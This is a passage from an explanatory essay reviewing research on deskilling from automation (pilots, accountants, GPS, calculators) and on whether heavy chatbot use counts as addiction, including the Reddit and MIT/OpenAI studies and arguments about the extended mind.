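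The researchers also introduced instrument faults without telling the pilots, and disabled the system that would have announced the faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit became wrong, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

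These results do not prove that the pilots had lost skill, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers and the study had no comparison group. Pilots who had never used automation might also have failed to handle some of the faults. The copilot was working with the researchers and held back the advice that a real copilot would give.

Practice could also explain part of the contrast between hand-flying and navigation. Eleven of the pilots sometimes flew with only the autopilot off, which gave them some practice at hand-flying but none at navigating by beacons. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe is more convincing, because manual and mental skills went unused for the same time. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without any flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they had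 become significantly worse at recalling procedures and at other mental parts of the job.

In principle, pilots could keep those mental skills fresh by following what the computer does. Bainbridge doubted that people can watch a machine closely for long when little happens, and the simulator sessions support her. Pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight. But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and a pilot who was inattentive that day would make more errors whatever their habits.

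### Accountants who lost their software

A group of accountants in Finland lost their automation permanently, rather than for a few hours as the pilots did. Their firm had used a program that calculated depreciation, the yearly loss in value of assets such as buildings and machines. Accounting rules and tax rules can give different figures for the same machine, and someone has to track the difference for years. The program tracked it and filled in the tax forms. In 2015, managers who wanted fewer separate systems replaced the program with a general accounting system that didn't do these tasks.

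Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed the staff afterwards for *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). The accountants had not realized that the old program allocated the depreciation differences, so nobody did it by hand. They noticed only when the balance sheets didn't match. One accountant had known how to do the work before the program arrived but had forgotten parts of it. Another had never done it by hand and so had never learned how.

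The 2018 paper puts the period of automation at more than a decade, and *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) repeats that figure. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same firm, includes a detailed timeline showing that the period was seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

The later paper, based on 25 interviews with 16 people, explains how skill erosion can reinforce itself. Calculating depreciation was tedious, so the accountants relied on the program. It made almost no mistakes, so they stopped checking its reports and paid less attention in training sessions. Their skill faded, which made the manual work even harder and increased their need for the program.

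Their managers went through a similar process. The department was doing well, so they saw no reason to test anyone's skills or require training. One employee had the job of keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but left soon after the managers dropped the program.

The program also had a function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely used it. One recalled that she stopped thinking for herself because everything was "already thought out behind the software". Bainbridge's irony applies here too, since the program's reliability made it seem safe to stop practising.

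This is the best real example so far of the drug comparison's fourth premise, that lost skill makes the next use more attractive. The accountants pleaded with their managers to automate the work again. But they had also welcomed the program in 2008, when they still had the skill, because the work was already tedious, so their pleas don't show how much of the demand came from lost skill.

The evidence also comes from people's memories rather than tests of their skill. Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems. Some of the trouble would have affected fully skilled accountants too, because the allocation function was missing. One accountant recalled that the planners had dismissed it as a "luxury feature". The researchers built their model of self-reinforcing erosion to fit this one firm. Professional accountants they consulted found it relevant to their work, but nobody has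 measured how strong each step is.

### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

In several experiments, people who followed satellite navigation directions learned less about the route than people who used a map or found their own way. This does not show that they had become worse at finding their way in general.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) studied 50 regular drivers in Montreal, who reported how many hours they had used satellite navigation in their lives. The drivers then searched for objects in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. The mazes tested whether the drivers remembered where things were relative to the landmarks or only learned a series of turns.

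Drivers with more experience of satellite navigation did slightly worse on 5 of the 11 measures. The strongest correlation was −0.26, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, so they used one-tailed intervals, which make it easier to rule out zero. A conventional 95 percent interval for the strongest correlation would run from about −0.50 to 0.02, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

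Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more on three of the 11 measures, in one case with a correlation of −0.68. The two sets of results are not very consistent. One maze had two test rounds. In the first study, lifetime use predicted worse scores in the first round but not clearly in the second, while in the follow-up the decline appeared only in the second. With 13 people and so many measures, some strong correlations could easily arise by chance.

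Dahmani and Bohbot argue that satellite navigation caused the decline. They reason that if people used it because they were bad at finding their way, heavy users would also rate their own sense of direction as poor, but heavy users did not. However, these self-ratings had no clear relationship with any result in one maze, and in the other, people who rated their sense of direction higher did worse in the second round. Someone could therefore have a weak spatial memory, use satellite navigation a lot and still believe they had a good sense of direction.

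A larger study with a plan published in advance found a similarly unclear pattern. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, had 61 students learn the layout of a virtual campus. Students who felt more dependent on satellite navigation did worse (a correlation of −0.34). Those who reported using it more for turn-by-turn directions also did somewhat worse (−0.23), but chance could explain that. Relying on the tool may weaken the skill, or people who navigate poorly may rely on it more. Topete and colleagues note that both could be true, each making the other worse, as with the accountants.

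They also asked 249 people how they used satellite navigation. People most often used it to check traffic and arrival times, which nobody could do from memory. They used it less in places they knew, whether their sense of direction was good or poor. Total hours of use are therefore a crude measure of how much navigation someone has handed over to the device.

### Calculators in school

Calculators are the most reassuring of the older tools. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, combined 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. When students who had used calculators in lessons took tests without them, weaker students of all ages and average high school students had become better at calculating on paper. The strongest students and average younger students had become neither better nor worse. Students of all ages had become better at solving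 problems.

Earlier research had found one exception among average students in the fourth grade, who are about nine or ten years old. Those who used calculators did slightly worse at calculation than those who did not. A calculator may do more harm to children who are still learning the arithmetic it performs.

Calculators can improve students' ability to do arithmetic without them when teachers combine their use with mental and other methods, according to a 2018 review by Jeremy Hodgen and colleagues, quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*. The review rates the evidence on calculators as strong. Students taught this way also tend to use calculators less, and to use them better. The review recommends that primary pupils use them regularly but not every day, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*.

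This is good evidence that a tool which gives instant answers need not prevent learning, but much weaker evidence about deskilling. Ellington found too few studies of skill retention to draw a conclusion. The studies also covered children in lessons, where a teacher decided when to put the calculator away, so the findings may not apply to an adult who has had no such teacher and has not divided on paper for 30 years.

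### How fast skills fade and return

Research on skills that people stop using altogether gives a rough idea of how fast skills fade. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from such research. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of their training, a very large loss. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones, as they did among the pilots. Researchers usually teach people a new skill and then stop the practice, so an expert with 20 years of experience would probably lose less.

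Aviation rules reflect the same difference. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, as long as they carry no passengers. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which demands more thought.

Automation usually reduces practice without ending it, so these figures are better treated as an upper limit. The pilots still flew more than 600 hours a year, and the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study did many procedures without AI. Skills should decline less over a few months of reduced practice than over a few months without any.

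Relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorizing lists of meaningless syllables. A month later, he could no longer recite a list, but relearning it took about a fifth less time than learning it had. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork later proposed that disuse makes a memory harder to retrieve without erasing it. If they are right, a poor score on a first unaided attempt exaggerates how much a person has permanently lost.

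The accountants recovered too, though it took effort. They worked backwards from the old program's reports, studied the tax rules and attended compulsory courses. By mid-2017, about two years after they lost the program, their skills were clearly improving. Nobody tested whether accountants who had forgotten the work caught up faster than those who had never learned it, though research on relearning suggests they should have.

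If relearning also makes it easier to escape lock-in, as in Lambiotte's simulations, former experts should find it easier to give up AI than people who have used it from the start.

### Skills and basic abilities

Forgetting how to calculate depreciation is a much smaller loss than becoming worse at thinking. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 article by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, including Evan Risko, distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. Skills are learned through practice, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities that many skills depend on, such as selective attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it).

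They expect people who hand a task over entirely to AI to lose the skill or fail to acquire it, because skills depend on practice. Their main examples are the Turkish mathematics experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study, although the fall in the Polish study may have had other causes. They think basic abilities may be more resilient, because they are hard to change even when people try. Training on a memory task makes people better at that task but hardly improves their thinking in general. A review they cite concluded that where training does help, people mostly learn to use their existing capacity more efficiently rather than gaining more.

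This evidence is indirect. It shows that extra exercise does little to raise basic abilities, but it doesn't show whether years with less exercise would lower them. Similarly, extra vitamin C does little for a well-fed person, but going without it causes scurvy. Training studies also tend to last weeks, while someone could use AI for most of a lifetime.

Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is a further reason for caution, because it seems to raise basic abilities modestly. They cite a 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob that found a gain of about one to five IQ points for each extra year of school. If years of mental work at school can raise these abilities, doing much less of that work in childhood might leave them lower. Cash and colleagues leave open whether offloading to AI for many years, or from an early age, could have that effect.

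The research on satellite navigation comes closest to testing whether offloading one task can erode a more general ability. A virtual maze is quite unlike a drive through Montreal, so if drivers who relied on satellite navigation really got worse at mazes, their loss of skill extended beyond the task they had offloaded. The evidence for that decline is weak, but a larger study of the same kind would be a good way to answer the question.

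### How far the comparison with AI holds

Research on older tools supports the view that people lose mental skills they stop practising, and that a reliable tool can hide the loss. Both points should apply to AI. The results for pilots are especially concerning because the pilots' ability to keep track of a situation and notice that something was wrong declined more than their steering did, and AI takes over thinking much more often than manual work.

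But each of the older tools took over only one narrow kind of work.

| Tool | What it took over | What its users still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management computer | Calculating and tracking the route | Enter the route, monitor the flight and respond to problems |
| Depreciation software | Calculating depreciation and preparing tax reports | Enter the assets and do the rest of the accounts |
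| Satellite navigation | Choosing and following a route | Drive |
| Calculator | Arithmetic | Decide what to calculate and judge the answer |
| Generative AI | Any part of many mental tasks, or the whole of them | Whatever the user chooses to keep |

A student with a calculator still has to work out which calculation solves the problem, which may be why calculators did not harm problem-solving. A student with a chatbot can hand over that step too. Web search also left people more to do than AI does. Cash and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people researched a topic with either AI or Google, then wrote advice for a friend without help. The Google users had to open pages and combine what they found, which the AI system did for its users. The AI users spent less time learning, learned less, and wrote shorter, less helpful advice.

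AI's breadth does not necessarily make it more damaging to any one skill. The depreciation program handled every asset, every year, so the accountants got almost no practice, but someone who asks AI for help with a third of their emails still writes the other two-thirds. People who use AI for nearly everything are at greater risk, because they may have no other mental work left to practise on. None of the older tools could replace so much of a person's thinking, so we cannot infer from their history what 20 years of such use would do to someone.

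## Whether heavy use of AI is an addiction

The Finnish accountants pleaded for new software because they could no longer do the work by hand, but few people would call them addicts. People who say they are addicted to AI usually report instead that they want to use it less but cannot.

### What clinicians require

AI addiction is not an established diagnosis. One of the closest recognized conditions is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization includes in the ICD-11, its classification of diseases. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* reproduces the criteria. The person has impaired control over gaming, such as when they start and how long they play. They increasingly put it ahead of other interests and daily activities. They keep playing, or play more, even though gaming has seriously damaged their family life, education, work or another important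 part of their life. These signs should all be evident for at least 12 months.

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. It gives nine criteria, and a person must meet five within a year. According to *Game Addiction Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample*, researchers agree most about four of them: failed attempts to cut down or stop, loss of interest in earlier hobbies, continuing despite problems, and losing or endangering a relationship, job or education. The other five are more controversial: preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deceiving others about one's gaming, and gaming to escape a bad mood.

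Someone could therefore reach the threshold on the controversial criteria alone. For example, a keen player might think about a game all day, need longer sessions to enjoy it, get irritable without it, play to forget his worries and lie to his parents about how much he plays. He would meet five criteria, even if he did well at school and had never tried to stop.

Tolerance and withdrawal are weak evidence of addiction, even for drugs. EBSCO's *DSM criteria for substance use disorders* explains that a patient can become physically dependent on a painkiller while taking it as prescribed. LibreTexts' *Substance Use Disorders* adds that many drugs people do not abuse also cause physical dependence, and concludes that physical dependence is weak evidence of a disorder. Not every addiction involves tolerance. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future* reports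 that one questionnaire on compulsive internet use dropped tolerance because its developers found little sign of it. The review also reports that nobody has found a biological change in gamblers or internet users that matches the withdrawal they report.

Rising use and distress when access is cut off are even harder to interpret as signs of addiction in people who use AI. Someone who goes from ten minutes a day with an assistant in January to two hours a day in June may have found more tasks the assistant does well, and a person who gets upset during an outage may have a deadline that afternoon.

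### Habit, practical dependence and weak resolve

Three other patterns can look like addiction because they involve heavy use of AI. They differ in what happens when a person decides to stop.

| Pattern | Why the person keeps using AI | What happens when they decide to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | They open it without thinking | They slip a few times, then manage |
| Practical dependence | Their work or life is organized around it | They can stop, but it costs them time, quality or income |
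| Acting against one's better judgement | The answer is tempting at that moment | They sometimes resist and sometimes give in |
| Addiction | They cannot control the urge, despite serious harm | They fail repeatedly, even with a workable alternative |

Distress and impairment when a tool is unavailable do not by themselves show addiction. Suppose a programmer's coding agent goes down for an afternoon, and he gets nothing done, snaps at a colleague and keeps checking whether the service is back. On a broad definition, this could be called withdrawal, but a rural nurse whose car won't start is in much the same position, and she is not addicted to driving. Addiction harms people while they are using, whereas the programmer's trouble started with the outage and will end when the service returns.

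He may still have a problem. He may have forgotten how to do the work, or his employer may have set deadlines that nobody could meet by hand. Neither would show that he has lost control. To judge that, we would need to know whether he has tried to use the agent less, whether he had another way of doing his job, and whether he carried on despite serious harm. If he has never wanted to stop, we cannot tell from the outage whether he could. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* makes a similar distinction, describing dependence as voluntarily giving up independent thinking and reserving "addiction" for a clinical condition with symptoms such as craving.

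A student who asks a chatbot for the answers to her problem sets, and wishes she didn't, is closer to addiction because she is acting against her own judgement, like the chess players who used a button they knew would hurt their game. But most people sometimes do what they think they shouldn't, such as staying up too late before an exam. Her problem sets also count towards her grade, which gives her a reason to give in.

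One way to judge her case is to see whether she keeps asking the AI for answers once the problem sets are ungraded. If she stops, she was responding to the grades. If she has blocked the site and deleted her account several times, goes back even when nothing is due, and has been failing courses for a year as a result, her behaviour meets clinicians' main requirements for gaming disorder.

### The case for a new addiction

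Researchers began proposing names for an AI addiction soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Addressing the Mental Health Implications of ChatGPT Dependency*, Garcia (2024) discusses a "ChatGPT-Dependency Disorder", in which people rely excessively on the chatbot for company, decisions and emotional support. Garcia calls the idea speculative. Kooli and colleagues proposed a "generative AI addiction syndrome" in 2025.

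One argument for treating AI separately is that its users take an active part. Someone who scrolls through videos mostly receives what others have made, while a chatbot's user asks, corrects and builds on the replies. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) credit this point to Kooli and colleagues and add that a gambling machine does not adapt to the gambler's mood, whereas a chatbot responds to its user and simulates understanding. These differences give reason to expect that AI could hold people's attention in new ways, but they are not evidence that its users have lost control.

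*Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) describes how such a loss might come about. ChatGPT gives every question a serious answer, can refer back to earlier conversations, and makes people feel competent by helping them finish things. Users may become so absorbed that they lose track of time, which the paper connects with tolerance. But people can also lose track of time reading a good novel without coming to need longer ones. The paper uses "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour and does not apply formal diagnostic criteria, so its argument could hold even if there were few or no clinical cases.

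### What people say on Reddit

The most detailed evidence for AI addiction comes from people who believe they have it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums.

The researchers found the forums by searching Google for words such as "AI", "chatbot", "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". Within each forum, they used a language model to rank posts by how closely they matched a query about addiction, AI chatbots or both, and read the top 100. They also collected up to three of the most popular comments on each post they kept. This gave them 794 entries posted between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They then kept only those in which people described their own addictive use.

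This is a sensible way to learn what such people experience, and the researchers chose it partly because they consider cases relatively rare. It cannot show how common the problem is, because people who use AI heavily without worrying about it had no reason to post. No one could check the accounts either, and the three people who sorted the entries came mainly from computer science and could not diagnose the writers.

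The researchers attribute the appeal of chatbots to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get anything they want with minimal effort. A chatbot will continue any story, play any character or pursue any question, and the user can adjust the result until it suits them. One person kept thinking of ways to continue the countless stories they had begun. The "AI Genie" idea resembles the first premise of the drug comparison, that AI gives people a reward without the work, but here the reward is often the conversation itself rather than a finished task.

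Shen and colleagues distinguish three types of addiction. In 125 entries, people were absorbed in role-play with fictional characters. In another 86, they were attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Only 13 concerned the "epistemic rabbit hole", in which people compulsively ask one question after another. The type was unclear in the remaining 110.

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The table gives four of the symptoms for entries whose type was clear.

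| Symptom reported | Role-play (83 entries) | Companionship (58 entries) | Endless questions (9 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot dominates thoughts and behaviour | 55 | 27 | 4 |
| Use interferes with other tasks | 28 | 19 | 6 |
| Unable to cut down | 19 | 13 | 0 |
| Distress when unable to use it | 14 | 13 | 1 |

Some of these accounts describe the signs of addiction that clinicians look for. One person reinstalled the app every time they deleted it, had lost interest in old hobbies, and felt physical pain in their chest when doing anything else. In 28 entries, people rated an attempt to cut down or stop, and in 15 of those they said it had not helped.

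None of the nine entries in the third group, people who ask endless questions, included an inability to cut down, but nine entries are too few to conclude much from that. In the other two groups, about 23 percent of the entries with symptoms included it. If the true rate were the same in the third group, a sample of nine would still contain no such cases about one time in ten. One person in the third group did describe trying to stop and being drawn back by the desire to look things up.

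Shen and colleagues found that people opened more conversations at once or turned to chatbots for more kinds of task and support, and suggest that this broadening may be a form of tolerance. They did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time for the same effect. The broadening could be tolerance, but people also find more uses for a spreadsheet as they get to know it, so broader use does not distinguish an addictive product from a useful one.

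### The case against, and the reply

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers are turning ordinary behaviour into an illness. They found at least four questionnaires for measuring ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They write that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning before calling a behaviour addictive, and that studies of chatbots had not provided it. They see the idea as part of a long history of panics about new technologies and warn that it could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

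The first part of this criticism is hard to answer. Anyone whose job depends on ChatGPT will score high on a questionnaire about whether they think about it often, use it more than before and miss it when it is down. The total score cannot reveal an addiction unless some questions cover loss of control and harm, and the answers to those count for more than the rest. Some later questionnaires also cover harm. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, include impaired functioning as one of four parts of a scale they gave to 919 undergraduates. But a student's own rating of impairment is much weaker evidence than failed courses or a clinician's assessment.

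Shen and colleagues reply that real problems would then go undiagnosed, which also harms people. They offer the Reddit accounts as the examples of harm that critics had said were missing. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, calls AI addiction "a growing problem causing many harms" that some researchers deny. The study supports the claim that some people describe serious harm, but it did not measure whether their number is growing.

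The two sides are also partly talking about different people. Critics object to questionnaires about ChatGPT, which researchers have given mostly to students. Of the entries whose type Shen and colleagues could identify, 94 percent were about role-play or companionship. Someone who neglects school to spend all day with fictional characters may well need help, but we can infer little from that about a student who uses ChatGPT for every essay.

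Clinicians can help such a person without a new diagnosis. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025) compares free chatbots to the samples a drug dealer hands out in a schoolyard, but concludes that it is far too early to add chatbot addiction to diagnostic manuals. In the meantime, it recommends that clinicians ask patients with new or worsening symptoms about their chatbot use, and draw on treatments for other behavioural addictions. Asking would identify many of the cases that worry Shen and colleagues, without labelling everyone who scores highly on a questionnaire as addicted.

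### Compulsive use, over-reliance and emotional dependence

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for several things. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use published from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them into three main strands. They found that researchers used "addiction", "dependence" and "over-reliance" almost interchangeably.

- **Compulsive use** is use that people find hard to control. Studies in this strand consistently link it with depression, loneliness and social anxiety.
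- **Cognitive over-reliance** means handing over too much of one's thinking. It tends to accompany academic stress and high expectations of what AI can do.
- **Emotional dependence** is attachment to the chatbot itself. It is more common among people who are lonely or anxious in their relationships, and among those who see the chatbot as warm or humanlike.

A person can have one of these problems without the others. The programmer in the outage may be over-reliant without any compulsion, and a lonely person may be deeply attached to a chatbot they never ask for help with work. Dagnino and colleagues hypothesize that the three are still connected, because a system that is always available and never judges its user is both a convenient assistant and a comfortable companion.

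The questionnaires often fail to distinguish between compulsion, affection and a good opinion of the product, so a high score may indicate any of them. One study of students combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" in a single score. It also included a statement about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which a satisfied user with no problem would agree with. Researchers had adapted other questionnaires from ones on social media, smartphones and, in one case, fast food.

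Nearly all of the studies were surveys, and most questioned people only once, so they cannot show what causes what. One found that compulsive ChatGPT users had more burnout, anxiety and trouble sleeping, but exhausted people also have good reason to hand work to ChatGPT. Montag and Becker (2026) argue in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* that explanations need to include many genetic and environmental causes together, not just AI. More than half of the studies used university students and almost half came from China, so stress at competitive universities may explain some of the pattern.

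Dagnino and colleagues write that much of what researchers call AI dependence may be sensible delegation, like relying on a calculator. They consider use problematic when it involves impaired functioning, loss of control or distress. This is close to what Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues require, but Dagnino and colleagues also think that criteria borrowed from other addictions miss much of what is new about AI, such as preferring a chatbot's company to that of people.

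### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A large randomized experiment could in principle show whether chatbot use makes people dependent. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. The researchers asked all participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of conversation with three kinds of topic. The conversations used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Some participants could talk about anything, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

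Fang and colleagues did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT, and they had no group that went without it. Loneliness and time spent with other people fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialized less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This is the result that most resembles addiction, but it is only a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk, and someone going through a lonely month may talk for longer.

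People randomly assigned to use the chatbot with an engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to use text. This shows that design can increase use, although part of the difference may be that speaking takes longer than reading.

After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice reported less emotional dependence and less problematic use than people who used text. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the form of the conversation also affected how much time people spent. Six minutes a day was more than most of the text group spent, but about average for people who used the engaging voice. If people prone to dependence also talk for longer, adjusting for time would make text look worse than voice even if it did no more harm.

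The trial also included few people who were near addiction. After the first week, average scores were 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales where 1 is the lowest score. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, far less than a programmer who works with an agent all day.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, attributes the questionnaire for problematic use to Yu and colleagues. According to Dagnino and colleagues, they based it on the DSM's framework for internet gaming disorder. A person could therefore score somewhat higher because of one of the disputed criteria, such as preoccupation, without having lost control.

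Longer use went with a greater increase in emotional dependence among participants assigned impersonal topics than among those who could talk about anything. This fits Dagnino and colleagues' suggestion that people who start with practical uses of AI may gradually become attached to it. But the participants were chatting, with no work to finish, and again they chose how long to continue.

### Work and study compared with companionship

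The evidence that AI use has drug-like features is much stronger for companionship and role-play than for work and study, although much of it is self-reported.

| Feature | Work and study | Companionship and role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Needing more for the same effect | Use sometimes rises, with no clear tolerance | Some studies report tolerance, but Shen and colleagues found broader use instead |
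| Distress when use stops | More boredom and less motivation, with occasional reports of anxiety | 27 of 141 Reddit entries with symptoms |
| Worse performance when use stops | Several experiments | Rarely studied |
| Failure to cut down | Isolated accounts | 32 of 141 Reddit entries with symptoms |
| Interference with the rest of life | Isolated accounts and surveys that cannot show the cause | 47 of 141 Reddit entries with symptoms |

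Worse performance without the tool is the best-supported feature for work and study. Dagnino and colleagues give another example from an experiment in which students who had worked with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding once it was unavailable. Neither this nor the programmer's lost afternoon shows a loss of control. Distress seems mild in comparison. The office workers who became bored after losing ChatGPT could still do the next task. One of the few Reddit users who described stronger distress said the thought of going back to Google made them anxious.

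*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that interview-style studies of young people have found withdrawal-like distress, tolerance and relapse. These studies also describe emotional attachment and pulling away from other people, so their findings may apply more to using AI for companionship than for homework.

The Reddit study had no category for people who use AI mainly for work. Its third type comes closest, but some of those people were trying to convince themselves that their endless questions were productive. An employee who asks for a report, by contrast, gets one and then has a reason to stop, while a story or a friendship has no obvious end. This may be why so few of the accounts are about work, though people who overuse AI at work may also be less likely to think of it as an addiction and post about it.

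The drug comparison lacks evidence for its fifth premise, that people continue against their own considered wishes. Nobody has shown that people who use AI for work or study often try to cut down and repeatedly fail. Researchers could test this by recruiting heavy users who want to use it less, giving them enough time to do their work without AI, and following them for a year. Those who depended on it only for practical reasons should be able to stop under these conditions. If some kept going back while their work, health or relationships suffered, there would be a much stronger case for calling them addicted.

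## When losing a skill to AI is a harm

People can lose a skill to AI without being addicted to it, and they may be no worse off. Few office workers today could copy a manuscript in fine handwriting, and hardly any of them are bothered by that. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, lists scribes and archers among the workers whose trades earlier inventions ended. Experiments can show that a skill has declined, but whether the decline is harmful also depends on what the skill was for.

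### Tools as part of the mind

The most radical reason not to worry is that someone who relies on a tool may not have lost anything. The philosophy paper *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person's mind can include objects outside the head. In its main example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes everything he learns. He looks up the address there and goes too.

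Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the notebook guides his actions the way memory guides hers.

Clark and Chalmers care about whether information is usually there when the person needs it, as it is with Otto's notebook or a pocket calculator that its owner always has to hand. Otto could lose his notebook, but they point out that Inga's memory isn't perfectly safe either, since she might drink too much or a surgeon might damage her brain.

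If Clark and Chalmers are right, a translator who always has access to her AI system has moved part of her skill outside her head, and testing her without it is like testing Otto without his notebook. Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) and wrote that building "hybrid thinking systems" is part of human nature.

A chatbot is not much like Otto's notebook, though. Clark and Chalmers list four features of his case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can reach the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he wrote it down because he had already accepted it. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. But Otto's automatic trust is sensible because he has already accepted what the notebook contains, and a chatbot's user hasn't already accepted a new answer. People who trust such answers automatically may be over-relying on the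 chatbot. If they check each answer, they are treating it as an adviser rather than a memory.

Even if an AI system counted as part of someone's mind, giving up a skill to it could still be a bad trade. Otto would presumably prefer to have Inga's memory. The blogger erikjohannes, in *Outsourcing thinking*, objects that losing a phone and losing part of a brain differ greatly in likelihood and consequences. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On that view, a company that withdrew an AI system would come closer to injuring its users than to inconveniencing them, which is a reason to be careful about depending on one.

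### The "lump of cognition"

A more practical argument is that people who hand over some of their thinking can do more of another kind. In economics, the "lump of labour fallacy" is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. A new car factory, for example, creates work for mechanics, whose need for tools creates work for toolmakers. In *The lump of cognition fallacy*, Masley says people make the same mistake about thinking, and credits the title phrase to Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive.

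Masley's examples come mostly from ordinary life. Someone who watches *The Lord of the Rings* has left the story, the music and the sets to other people, but may think about the film for days. Following a recipe lets Masley cook more ambitious meals than he could invent. He has chatbots search for sources on a topic, then reads and checks them himself.

This shows that people can hand over some of their thinking and still have as much to think about, but how they use the time they save varies. The Middlebury students who were allowed AI used the time to read more, while most of the Chinese students who used it just finished their homework sooner.

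erikjohannes agrees that there is no fixed amount of thinking, but sees a second fallacy in the idea that it doesn't matter what people think about. A researcher who has a chatbot do all of a project's administration gains time for research, but may then know too little about the project to make good decisions about it. He also recalls learning to improvise jazz on the piano. Practising improvisation mostly led him to repeat himself, until a tutor explained that he first had to learn many existing tunes by heart.

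Masley accepts that people should do their own thinking when it builds knowledge they will need later, shows care for someone, is worth experiencing for itself, or would be deceptive to fake, and when a problem is high-stakes and they don't fully trust the tool. His critic agrees with nearly all of this but believes these cases make up much more of daily life than Masley does. They therefore disagree partly about how much people learn from dull work, which experiments could measure.

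The ability to do a job without AI is also worth less in practice when AI does the job better. Suppose a translator working alone makes six mistakes in a document, and her AI system makes two. If she gets out of practice and would make nine on her own, her clients will not notice as long as she uses the system and it keeps working.

### Reasons to keep a skill

The most familiar reason to keep a skill is that the tool may not be there when needed. The Finnish accountants lost their software and were still rebuilding their knowledge two years later. In the essay *Tools that Enrich Us*, morphenius considers it fine to lose arithmetic if a calculator is always there when needed and the person has no other use for the skill.

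But people also depend on farmers and power stations, and few learn to farm in case the shops close. Whether it is worth practicing a skill that AI can handle depends on how often the AI fails, how much harm a failure does and how long the practice takes. Suppose an accountant needs 12 hours of practice a year to stay competent, and her AI system is down for one eight-hour day that year. Even if she gets nothing done that day, she loses less time than the practice would have taken. A pilot who cannot fly without automation may crash during an equally rare failure. An organization can also keep a second system or a few trained people instead of keeping everyone in practice.

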